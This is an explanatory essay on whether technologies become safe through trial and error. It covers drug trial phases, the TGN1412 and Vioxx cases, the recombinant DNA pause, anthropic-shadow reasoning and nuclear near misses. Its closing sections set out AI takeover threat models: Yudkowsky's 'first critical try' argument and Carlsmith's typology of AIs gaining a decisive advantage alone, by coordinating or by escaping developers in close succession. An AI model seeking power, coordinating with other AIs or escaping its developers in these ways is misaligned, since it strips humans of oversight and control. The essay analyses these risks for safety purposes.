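The 1938 law covered sales, and for more than twenty years the FDA did little to regulate experiments. Company representatives handed out samples of unapproved drugs to local doctors and asked how their patients had done. Junod reports that the FDA's former chief counsel recalled a typical reply, in which the doctor said that eight patients had tried the drug and "they all got along fine".

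Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, and many of the affected children had shortened or missing limbs. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve the drug because the evidence of its safety was mostly anecdotal. The company had to show that the drug was safe, so she did not have to show what harm it did.

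But the company had already sent thalidomide to 1,200 American doctors, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012). About 20,000 Americans took it, many without knowing that it was experimental, and 17 babies were born with deformities as a result. The law that kept thalidomide out of pharmacies had also allowed a trial several times larger than most modern ones, and it left very little record of what happened to the patients.

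Senator Estes Kefauver began pushing for a new drug law before the scandal, mainly because of high prices and misleading advertising. Congress passed it unanimously in October 1962. Companies now had to prove in controlled studies that a drug worked, and they had to wait for the FDA's explicit approval. The requirement to prove effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. More relevant were the controls on experiments, which required researchers to test a drug on animals and notify the FDA before giving it to people, and to get the patients' informed consent. In 1963 the FDA also defined the phases of a human trial.

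### How trial phases limit the damage

Under the current American rule, eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, Phase 1 tests how the body handles a drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises, usually in 20 to 80 people. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works, in at most a few hundred patients. Phase 3 compares the drug's benefits and risks in up to several thousand patients. After approval, researchers keep watching for harm in ordinary use.

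The rule of three from aircraft testing also applies to drug trials. If none of n people suffers a particular harm, it probably affects fewer than about 3 in n. For each stage, the table gives the rarest harm that has a 95% chance of appearing at least once, assuming everyone takes the drug. If half take a placebo (a dummy treatment), the harm has to be about twice as common to have the same chance of appearing.

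| Stage | People exposed | Rarest harm likely to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20–80 | 1 in 7 to 1 in 27 |
| Phase 2 | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| Phase 3 | 300–3,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Ordinary use | 1 million | 1 in 330,000 |

The more common a harm is, the earlier trials reveal it and the fewer people it hurts. A drug that poisons one person in ten will probably poison about eight in a phase 1 trial of 80. The same drug would poison about 100,000 people if a company sold it to a million without a trial.

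A trial can miss rarer harms, and the number of people they then hurt in the next stage depends on how much bigger that stage is. A harm just rare enough to be missed in a trial of n people will affect about 3N/n people in a stage of N. That is about 11 people when the numbers go from 80 to 300, 30 when they go from 300 to 3,000, and 80,000 when 80 million people use a drug after a trial of 3,000. The method protects people least when a drug goes from its last trial to the market, because that is by far the largest jump.

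FDA's *Step 3* estimates that 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% of those pass phase 2, and 25–30% of those pass phase 3, so 6–7% of the drugs that enter human trials pass all three. Many of the others fail because they do not work, which ends the project without necessarily injuring anyone.

### TGN1412: six volunteers in an hour

TGN1412 was an antibody for treating leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It activated T cells, a type of immune cell, by binding to a receptor on their surface called CD28. T cells normally need a second signal as well, but TGN1412 could activate them without it.

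Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the researchers gave the first human volunteers 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a dose 500 times smaller. On 13 March 2006, at a private trial unit in a London hospital, six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after the infusions. The men's immune systems released large amounts of cytokines, the proteins that drive inflammation, and within a day all six were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. They all survived, but *Living in LALA land?* notes that some had permanent injuries.

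Researchers still disagree about why the monkey tests gave no warning. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports that the part of the receptor outside the cell was identical to the human version in all 25 monkeys examined. The early explanation that the receptor differs slightly between monkeys and humans, which Attarwala (2010) repeats in *TGN1412*, therefore seems to be wrong. A better explanation, in *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model*, is that the T cells that respond most strongly to the drug keep CD28 in humans but lose it in macaques. If so, the 500-fold margin gave very little protection, because the monkeys had hardly any of the cells that made the men ill. *Living in LALA land?* suggests that the other end of the antibody also mattered.

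The researchers started a new infusion every ten minutes, so the first volunteer was already showing symptoms when they treated the last one about 70 minutes later, according to Attarwala. If they had waited two hours after the first dose, they would probably have injured one man instead of six. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that a British expert group later recommended giving the first dose of a high-risk drug to one person and allowing enough time for a reaction to develop before anyone else receives it.

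Waiting a few hours does not reveal harm that takes months to appear. Fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, had seemed safe in animals at a hundred times the human dose, and in 43 patients who took it for two or four weeks. In the 13th week of a longer trial, one patient's liver began to fail. The researchers stopped the trial, but other patients still fell ill. Five died, and two needed liver transplants to survive. When researchers later tested the drug on infected woodchucks, the animals also seemed well for eight weeks and began to fall ill in the twelfth.

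### Vioxx: a common harm that looked ordinary

Merck began selling the arthritis painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999. It raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, which are already common in older people. Thalidomide's effects were so unusual that doctors could notice a cluster, but a doctor whose 70-year-old patient has a heart attack has little reason to blame a painkiller.

Finding this kind of harm requires comparing large groups of patients. Suppose that 1% of patients would normally have a heart attack during a trial and that a drug raises this to 2%. Researchers would need about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant difference. If the drug instead gave 1% of patients a disease that nobody otherwise gets, a group of 300 patients taking it would very likely include at least one case.

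The early Vioxx trials also largely left out patients with heart disease, according to *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data*. Yet in Western Australia in 2000, 69% of older people on arthritis medicines were also taking medicines for cardiovascular disease.

A warning came within about a year of the launch. Merck had compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 patients, mainly to show that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that 0.5% of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those on naproxen. Without a placebo group, the trial couldn't show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that the trial's authors suggested the second explanation. But naproxen would have had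 to prevent four out of five heart attacks to explain the whole difference, far more than aspirin prevents.

The FDA and Merck added a warning to the label of Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. By then more than 80 million people had used it. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein et al., 2026) multiplies the two figures to get a possible 1.3 million extra cases worldwide. That is probably much too high, because many people took Vioxx for only a few weeks, far less time than the trial patients did. A common estimate for the United States is 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease.

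Regulators relied mostly on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects, who report fewer than a tenth of the serious ones. Moslemzadeh and colleagues instead used British medical records to study patients who had a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure, comparing their use of Vioxx just before the event with their use some months earlier. This method would have shown the danger within two years of the drug's launch, and a more standard one within three. But the researchers already knew which drug and which illnesses to check. A regulator that screened every drug against every common illness would also get many false alarms.

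Better monitoring would not have been enough, because Merck had a strong motive to read the evidence favourably. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that the published results of another Merck trial of Vioxx left out some of the deaths.

### The recombinant DNA pause

Keeping a first failure small was harder for geneticists, because bacteria multiply. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a common gut bacterium. Some colleagues feared that a laboratory worker might become infected and start an epidemic of an unknown disease, so Berg cancelled the experiment.

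In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked scientists to postpone the types of experiment that seemed most dangerous, and they voluntarily did so. The following February, participants at an international conference at Asilomar agreed to continue the pause on the riskiest work and to do everything else under safety rules. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued the rules as formal guidelines. Morone and Woodhouse describe how the guidelines worked.

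The guidelines banned six kinds of experiment. Scientists could not grow altered organisms in cultures larger than ten litres or deliberately release them, which kept experiments small. The other four bans covered DNA from certain dangerous microbes, genes for toxins that harm vertebrates, the creation of new plant diseases, and the transfer of drug resistance to disease-causing microbes. The NIH could make exceptions if the precautions were good enough.

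For all other experiments, the precautions became stricter as the possible hazard increased. Physical containment meant barriers such as air locks, air filters and shower rooms. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, usually a strain called *E. coli* K-12. A careless worker could let bacteria through the air lock but would not make them hardier, so the two protections were unlikely to fail for the same reason.

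### Testing the feared hazards

An epidemic would require an altered organism to escape and survive, to spread or pass on its new genes, and to be dangerous. Researchers could test each of these conditions separately. In at least four sets of studies, volunteers swallowed up to ten billion K-12 bacteria, and all the bacteria died within a few days. Over two years, other researchers regularly tested the stools of 64 people who worked with K-12 and never found the bacteria.

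The NIH also paid for an experiment in which researchers tried to create a dangerous organism. They put the DNA of a virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. Only one of thirteen combinations made the mice ill, and it did this much less often than the virus itself. In a similar experiment, hamsters developed tumours only when the bacteria carried two copies of the virus.

These results were mostly reassuring, but critics pointed out that the one harmful combination had infected mice by a route that had not existed before. Antibiotics or starvation could also make it easier for bacteria to settle in the gut, and some laboratory workers would be taking antibiotics.

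Most scientists in the field thought the risk was low, and the NIH relaxed its rules in steps. In 1978 it reduced the biological containment for K-12 experiments to the lowest level. In 1981 it exempted most of them from the rules, and by the spring of 1982 it had dropped every outright ban. In 1977 members of Congress had proposed sixteen bills to regulate the research, but none reached a floor vote.

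Morone and Woodhouse conclude that, of their five histories, recombinant DNA "most closely approximates" a complete use of their five strategies. They also call it the easiest of the five problems, because researchers could contain the hazard and test it. By contrast, engineers can't melt down enough reactors to learn how often a meltdown would breach the containment building.

The danger may have been small all along, as some scientists had maintained from the start. If so, the containment never had to stop a dangerous organism, and the clean record is no evidence that it could have. But in 1974 nobody had the evidence to settle the question. The precautions gave researchers time to collect it, and delayed some experiments by a few years. That delay seems reasonable given the possibility of an epidemic, even one that turned out to be very unlikely.

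Critics also suspected that scientists had played down the risks to keep politicians out of their laboratories, and that the NIH could not be impartial about research it funded. Morone and Woodhouse doubt that this explains the consensus. The Atomic Energy Commission both funded and regulated nuclear power, but experts kept arguing about reactors.

### Harms that have no small version

Staged exposure protects people only if harm on a small scale resembles harm on a large one. Longer trials with more typical patients can make the resemblance closer, but not for every harm. A careful trial of CFCs in 3,000 kitchens would have found them much safer than the refrigerants they replaced. The damage to the ozone layer depended on the total amount of CFCs in the atmosphere, so no household in the trial would have been worse off than its neighbours.

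A trial with living organisms may not stay small. A ten-litre flask limits exposure only if nothing that escapes can survive, so survival was the right thing to test first, but the results applied only to K-12 and similarly weak strains. By the early 1980s, researchers wanted to spray crops with bacteria they had altered to prevent frost damage, which had to survive outdoors to work. Thousands of safe laboratory experiments with feeble strains were weak evidence that these bacteria would be safe. In May 1984 a federal judge, John Sirica, delayed the first outdoor test. Researchers sprayed the bacteria on fields in California in 1987, with no known harm.

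## The cases side by side, and the failures that could not be recorded

Boilers, airliners and drugs became safe mostly through iteration, while lead, CFCs and cane toads did lasting harm before anyone could stop them. Adding five more technologies makes the comparison less dependent on a few famous cases.

- **Railways.** At Armagh in Ireland in 1889, ten carriages rolled back down a hill into another train and killed about 80 people. Within three months Parliament made automatic brakes compulsory on passenger trains, which inspectors had been recommending for years.
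- **Bridges.** The Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge in Washington State twisted apart in a moderate wind in 1940, four months after it opened. Nobody died, and engineers began testing models of long bridges in wind tunnels.
- **Dams.** In August 1975 a typhoon destroyed the Banqiao dam and dozens of others in central China. Estimates of the deaths run from 26,000 to more than 200,000, and the government treated the details as a state secret for decades.
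- **Household electricity.** Fuses, earthed plugs and switches that cut the current when it leaks through a person each dealt with a known way of dying. The American wiring code dates from 1897, but new rules mostly apply to new wiring, so an old house can keep its faults.
- **Chemical plants.** The 1984 leak at Bhopal injured nearly 200,000 people as well as killing thousands. Two years later the United States began requiring companies to tell local communities which dangerous chemicals they held.

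In 1988, Morone and Woodhouse called Bhopal "the worst civilian technological disaster in history". The Banqiao dam failure had killed several times as many people nine years before Bhopal, but hardly anyone outside China knew about it. So a disaster can be missing from the record even when millions of people survive it.

### The scores

In the table, a score of 2 means that a technology largely met a condition, 1 that it partly met it, and 0 that it hardly met it. The scores cover the period when people were trying to control the danger, or should have been.

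| Technology | Survivable | Visible | Numerous | Informative | Correctable | Motive and authority | Outcome | Irreversible for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | became safe | victims |
| Railways | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | became safe | victims |
| Bridges | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | became safe | victims |
| Household electricity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | became safe | victims |
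| Airliners | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | became safe | victims; supersonic industry |
| Drugs | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | became safe | victims |
| Dams | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | mixed | victims |
| Nuclear reactors | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | mixed | victims; some owners |
| Chemical plants | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | mixed | victims |
| Pesticides | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | mixed | victims; wildlife |
| Space probes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | mixed | project |
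| Nuclear tests | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | mixed | victims |
| Recombinant DNA | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | no known harm | nobody known |
| Leaded petrol | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | lasting harm | victims |
| CFCs | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | lasting harm | victims |
| Rabbits and cane toads | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | lasting harm | native wildlife |
| 1977 influenza | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | lasting harm | victims |

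Visibility best separates the six technologies that became safe from the four that did lasting harm. It averages 1.7 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, a gap of about 1.4. Correctability comes next with a gap of 1.25, then the number of failures with 1.1. The gaps for the other three conditions are below 0.7.

That lead depends on a single score. Australians could see rabbits everywhere within a decade of their release, so someone could reasonably give the rabbit case a 2 for visibility, which would put correctability first.

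A safer reading is that iteration needs both visibility and correctability. All six technologies that became safe score at least 1 on both, and all four that did lasting harm score 0 on at least one. Refiners could have taken the lead out of petrol at any time, but for decades few people saw a reason to. Australians saw the toads spreading but could not remove them. However, six conditions make fifteen possible pairs, and with only ten cases, one pair might separate the groups by luck. The scores may also be biased, because the scorer knew how each case had turned out.

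Several other scores are open to dispute:

- Boilers get 0 for motive and authority because British governments declined to act for most of the nineteenth century. The American steamboat inspectors of 1852 would deserve a 2.
- Reactors get 1 for the number of failures, which averages a great many stuck valves with very few meltdowns.
- The scores for recombinant DNA are mostly guesses, since nobody knows of a serious failure.
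- Nuclear tests get 2 for survivability because of Castle Bravo. If the first bomb had ignited the atmosphere, the right score would have been 0, and nobody would have been left to give it.

Sixteen of the seventeen technologies score 2 on survivability, so the comparison cannot show how much survivability matters, although it is the most important condition if a failure could kill everyone.

### Choosing what to compare

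People often predict how a new technology will turn out by looking at how similar ones did. The set of past cases they use is called a reference class, and choosing a different class can completely change the prediction.

Six of the seventeen technologies in the table became safe. Of the ten machines or structures, five became safe and none did lasting harm. Of the five that involve substances or organisms loose in the environment, none became safe and four did lasting harm. A mirror bacterium could belong with recombinant DNA, a laboratory technique with a clean record, or with the cane toad, an organism loose in the environment.

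How the cases are counted is also arbitrary. Rabbits and toads share a row, although they were released 76 years apart. Railways, bridges and boilers each have their own row but could be grouped as Victorian engineering.

A narrower class usually fits the new case better but contains fewer cases. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) gives an example from baseball. The Cleveland Indians had won the World Series twice in 114 years, which suggests a 1.8% chance in an average year, but counting only the seasons after 1948 gives no wins. Bookmakers gave them a 17% chance for 2018 because they had a good team that year. Bookmakers' adjustments can be checked against many baseball seasons, but nobody has a comparable record of predictions about dangerous new technologies.

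It is also unclear which features should count. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, notes that the first version of a new technology is almost always poor. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic took a day to send a short message and failed after three weeks. Weak first versions help safety, because a device that barely works usually can't do much damage. Korzekwa's clearest exception is the first nuclear weapon. Its designers worked in secret, in a hurry and with very scarce materials, so they solved most of the practical problems before they tested anything. Someone who classes a new project as an invention will therefore expect a weak first version, but may not if they class it as a wartime crash programme.

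Korzekwa says his sample was mostly technologies that people had suggested as examples of sudden progress, and that those with clear measures of performance got more attention. He thinks there is about an even chance that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong, and expects that new information would mainly lead him to apply the patterns to fewer technologies.

The cases may not form a useful class. Morone and Woodhouse argued that America had a good record because regulators used similar strategies each time, which is a reason to learn from the cases but not to treat the proportion that went well as a probability. They favored this over another explanation they considered, that people reacted to each danger in its own way and carried nothing over to the next. If that were true, we could infer little about a new hazard from past success.

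### The anthropic shadow

If a technology had killed everyone, no historians would be left to study it. A list of past technologies would therefore contain no such case, however dangerous technology had been, though it could include technologies that killed their inventors or bankrupted their makers.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes people underestimate the risk of catastrophe. They were writing mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions. Let P be the probability of an eruption in some long period and Q the probability that humanity survives one. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that survivors will find an eruption in their past is

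PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Suppose the probability of an eruption is P = 0.5, the probability that people survive one is Q = 0.1, and there are 1,000 planets like Earth. Eruptions strike 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. People also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Only 50 of the 550 planets with people left to study their history have had an eruption, or one in eleven. The true risk is one in two, which is 5.5 times as high.

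The effect grows as eruptions become deadlier. If nobody ever survives one, every planet with living observers has a record free of them, however likely they are. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for such events. They raise the same objection to the argument that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have not destroyed the Earth, since people could not have observed any other outcome. The later argument from white dwarfs and neutron stars partly avoids this objection, because astronomers could survive to notice a black hole swallowing a distant star.

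Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, whether or not they could have had different evidence. He accepts that among planets with the same risk, the survivors will have seen unusually few eruptions. But long survival is also evidence that the risk is low. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency of eruptions is a fair guide to the risk.

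The 5.5 figure describes what survivors will see if the risk is one half, but survivors know what they have seen and want to know the risk. Suppose the risk of an eruption is one half per period on a million planets and one in eleven on another million. After eleven periods, about 5,400 of the high-risk planets and 386,000 of the low-risk ones have had exactly one eruption. Each eruption kills everyone with probability 0.9, so people remain on about 540 of these high-risk planets and 38,600 of the low-risk ones. A survivor who finds one eruption in eleven periods is therefore 72 times as likely to be on a low-risk planet as on a high-risk one. The deaths don't change this ratio, because one eruption is equally deadly on either kind of planet.

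Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, whose planet is in no danger. She watches the Earth for many generations and sees no fatal eruption. Jill could have seen the Earth die, so nobody would object if she took its survival as evidence that eruptions are rare or mild. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything Jill knows about its history. The only difference is that he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason why that should be evidence about volcanoes.

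Ćirković and colleagues treat the Earth as if someone had picked it for having survived, whereas Thomas thinks nobody picked it. The same difference matters in medical research. If a researcher looks for 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are not evidence about the diet, because she would have found some however bad it was. If she instead picks at random ten young people who eat it, and all of them reach 100, that is strong evidence that the diet is good for them.

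Thomas's case for updating on survival is convincing, but it assumes that people should set their expectations by the known chances even when the number of people who will ever live depends on the outcome. Philosophers disagree about this assumption, and Thomas expects it to be controversial.

### Seven decades without nuclear war

Countries hostile to each other have had nuclear weapons since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, and more than seven decades have passed without a nuclear war. If the risk had been 1% a decade, the chance of getting through seven decades would have been 0.99^7, or 0.93. If it had been 50%, the chance would have been 0.5^7, or 0.008.

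If survivors can use these figures as evidence, the lower risk fits the record about 120 times as well as the 50% risk. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now give the 50% figure a probability of less than 1%. On the strongest version of the shadow argument, survivors cannot use the figures this way, because if a war would have killed everyone, people alive today would have found seven peaceful decades behind them whichever risk was correct.

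*Anthropics made easy?* argues that surviving the Cold War must count as some evidence that it was safe, because people were, by definition, more likely to survive a safe one. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* works through an example in which the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of ending humanity. It applies two rival theories of how people should reason about their own place in the world, and both give survivors odds of 90 to 1 in favour of the lower risk.

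The two theories sometimes disagree. Suppose there are many inhabited planets, each with its own cold war, and people compare themselves only with others who live after one. Every such person is a survivor whether or not cold wars are usually deadly, so on one of the theories, survival is not evidence of how deadly they are. If people instead compare themselves with everyone who ever lives, survival counts as evidence again. Part of the dispute is therefore about which reference class to use.

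Nuclear war is also a poor example of an event that leaves no observers. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* notes that even an all-out war between the superpowers would have left many people alive, and that more survivors would mean a weaker selection effect. Suppose a war would have cut the later population to a tenth, and that people can judge the risk only by how common their own experience is among everyone alive after seven decades. At a risk of 50% a decade, about 7% of those people would remember no war, compared with over 99% at a risk of 1%. The peaceful record would therefore still favour the lower risk by a factor of about 14.

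In a passage from *The Precipice* that *nuclear war anthropics* quotes, Toby Ord writes that selection has probably not distorted the historical record much. He adds that only a handful of papers have studied the question.

The record is weak evidence even if Thomas is entirely right. A risk of 10% a decade would have given a 48% chance of seven peaceful decades, about half the chance that a 1% risk would have given. With 95% confidence, seven peaceful decades rule out only risks above about 35% a decade, so determining whether the risk is 1% or 10% requires other evidence.

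### Near misses

Near misses leave witnesses, so they can supply some of that evidence. How much depends on how close each one came to war.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59 surfaced among American ships and aircraft to charge its batteries. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on board and later described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, searchlights and more than 300 cannon shells. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, has reconstructed what happened next. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war had begun, called for an urgent dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not go below at once. Arkhipov saw that the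 Americans were signalling, not attacking, and calmed Savitsky down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

The evidence does not clearly support the popular story that Arkhipov refused permission for a launch. The men who reported Captain Savitsky's order were not on the conning tower and did not see the exchange. Arkhipov was there, but in his only public account, in 1997, he avoided the question of the nuclear torpedo. Baum and colleagues note that, according to some accounts, Savitsky was never close to using it. The submarine commanders tried to keep the story quiet for almost 40 years, so for most of the Cold War nobody outside a small group could learn from it.

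In the second near miss, on 9 November 1979, a technician mistakenly loaded a training tape simulating a Soviet attack into a computer at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command. Screens showed 1,400 incoming missiles. Accounts differ on how seriously people took the warning. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes scepticism from the start, because relations with Moscow were fairly calm and the radars showed no missiles.

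More false alarms followed in 1980, and some bomber crews started their engines. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told President Carter that misleading warnings would occasionally happen. In a memo that Time describes, he also said there was "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable step because of ambiguous computer data. The radars and sceptical officers of 1979 partly support his claim, but one calm year can't show what the same people would have done in October 1962. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, said that such alerts were not rare and that complacency about them disturbed him.

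Historians know even less about the third case, a NATO exercise in November 1983 called Able Archer, which rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet forces in Eastern Europe prepared some of their own nuclear weapons. American documents released in 2021 suggest that one Soviet air commander ordered preparations for immediate nuclear use. But the available Politburo records do not mention the exercise, and several senior Soviet officials later denied any plan to strike first. Some of the relevant files remain secret, so the question is still open.

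Experts who have reviewed many such incidents draw opposite conclusions. Chatham House, a London policy institute, concluded that the world has been lucky, and that individuals sometimes prevented disaster by disobeying their instructions. *“On the brink”—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents, and found that the people in charge were nearly always careful and that none of the incidents came very close to war. President Kennedy put the chance of war in 1962 at "between one in three and even", but *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016) asks whether the threat was that serious.

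Both sides can cite Arkhipov's calm on the conning tower of B-59. It looks like luck to those who think another officer might have behaved differently, and like a working safeguard to those who think navies choose and train officers to behave as he did. An engineer can settle this kind of question by testing a part again, but no one can repeat the incident with a hundred other officers.

Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents, including the Second World War, and declined to estimate a probability from them because experts disagree so much about how close they came. With 60 independent near misses, the chance of at least one war would have been 6% if each had a one in a thousand chance of causing one, 45% at one in a hundred, and 95% at one in twenty. If survivors can treat the absence of a war as evidence, it counts against the one-in-twenty figure but hardly helps to choose between the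 other two.

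## The argument that advanced AI allows no second attempt

People survived every nuclear near miss, so they could study what had gone wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that AI will reach a point where a serious mistake leaves nobody to study it. He made the case in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone. It concerns alignment, which means giving an AI goals that are safe for people. Yudkowsky thinks researchers could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expects them to have neither.

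The argument has five steps:

1. At some point an AI, or a group of AIs, will have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could disempower humanity if it tried.
2. The first system with that advantage must be safe, because nobody could stop it. Running it is the first critical try, the first attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt.
3. Its builders must infer that it is safe from their experience with weaker systems, because a test of the real one could itself be the disaster.
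4. That inference is unreliable.
5. So the first critical try will probably fail, and nobody will get another.

The conclusion also assumes that an unsafe AI would try to take over. The usual reason for expecting this is that power helps with almost any goal. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes the philosopher Leonard Dung's version of the argument, which relies on this reasoning. Dung also argues that by 2100 people could build an AI capable of disempowering humanity.

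### From "AGI Ruin" to "Irretrievability"

Yudkowsky sets a low standard for success in *AGI Ruin*, where he would accept an AI that did some enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also argues that a careful developer cannot solve the problem by declining to build the system, because he expects five others to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading developer can.

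In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international agreement to stop developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone and its makers can still correct it, and "after", when the safeguards must already work.

Yudkowsky returned to this point in his 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which gives three historical examples. They are the spacecraft Viking 1, whose repair channel broke; the spacecraft Mars Observer, which failed in conditions that tests on Earth had not reproduced; and the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that France began building in 1929.

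French planners, who had learned from the First World War, expected a German force to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the wooded Ardennes, which would give their army time to respond. In May 1940 the Germans came through before the French could stop them, and France fell within weeks. Yudkowsky imagines an official in 1929 who argues that France has more than one attempt because its soldiers will fight many battles and can lose some. He calls this reasoning a fallacy of composition. Similarly, a shoe company can redesign its shoes many times, but it usually gets only one chance to become a successful business.

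One commenter, relying on the military historian Bret Devereaux and a history forum, objected that this misdescribes the Maginot Line. France built it to push a German attack towards Belgium, where the main French army could meet it, and the forts largely succeeded. The army then lost the decisive battle when the Germans broke through at Sedan, at the edge of the Ardennes, while its best mobile divisions were advancing into Belgium. French leaders had also underestimated how bad defeat would be, because they did not expect Germany to occupy Paris.

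So Yudkowsky blames the wrong part of the French plan, but France still had only one attempt at the plan as a whole. The analogy also understates the danger Yudkowsky sees in AI. France regained its independence in 1944 because Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were still fighting. If AI disempowered all of humanity, no allies would be left to reverse it.

In much of the essay, Yudkowsky complains that he has been misread. He denies that he ever wanted researchers to ignore early AIs and make a superintelligence safe by pure theory. He claims that everything they learn must come from experiments that do not kill everyone if they fail, and that those experiments differ from the real case in important ways, just as lending someone ten dollars differs from trusting them with a billion.

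Yudkowsky thinks competent engineers would refuse the project. An aerospace engineer asked to design a contagious virus that stops ageing would say that nobody has a good enough theory of how such a virus would work. He believes people understand ageing much better than they understand what happens inside an AI.

### Four ways to have a decisive advantage

*On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, examines the idea of a single attempt in detail. It distinguishes four types of decisive strategic advantage, which differ in how many AIs would have to seek power and whether those AIs would have to work together.

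| Type | What could happen | Prospects for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from others | People could keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs could take over together, and are able to coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Several AIs seek power within a short time, without coordinating, and people lose control | Harder still, because cutting off communication between the AIs is not enough |
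| Long-term correlation | The same happens over a longer time | Easier than the short-term type, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI gets a unilateral advantage. This is difficult because the obvious defence against a superhuman AI is another superhuman AI. A company facing a superhuman hacker may need a superhuman AI to protect its network, and armies may need AI to resist other armies' AI. The defending AIs would then hold a growing share of the world's power. Simpler software, tools that people can check for themselves and technologies that favour defence could reduce the need for defending AIs.

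Relying on several AIs protects people only if the AIs are unlikely to fail together. Suppose a takeover needs three AIs, and each has a one in ten chance of being willing to join. If each AI's willingness is independent of the others', the chance that all three are willing is one in a thousand. If the three are copies of the same model, the chance is close to one in ten. Engineers face the same problem with backup systems in aircraft and reactors.

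AIs could also act at the same time without agreeing to. A war might weaken governments and give many AIs a better chance of success at once. One AI's visible attempt might also lead others to join in the hope of being on the winning side. The timing matters because if a second AI escapes from its developer six months after the first, people may have already dealt with the first. Two escapes a few days apart would be much harder to handle.

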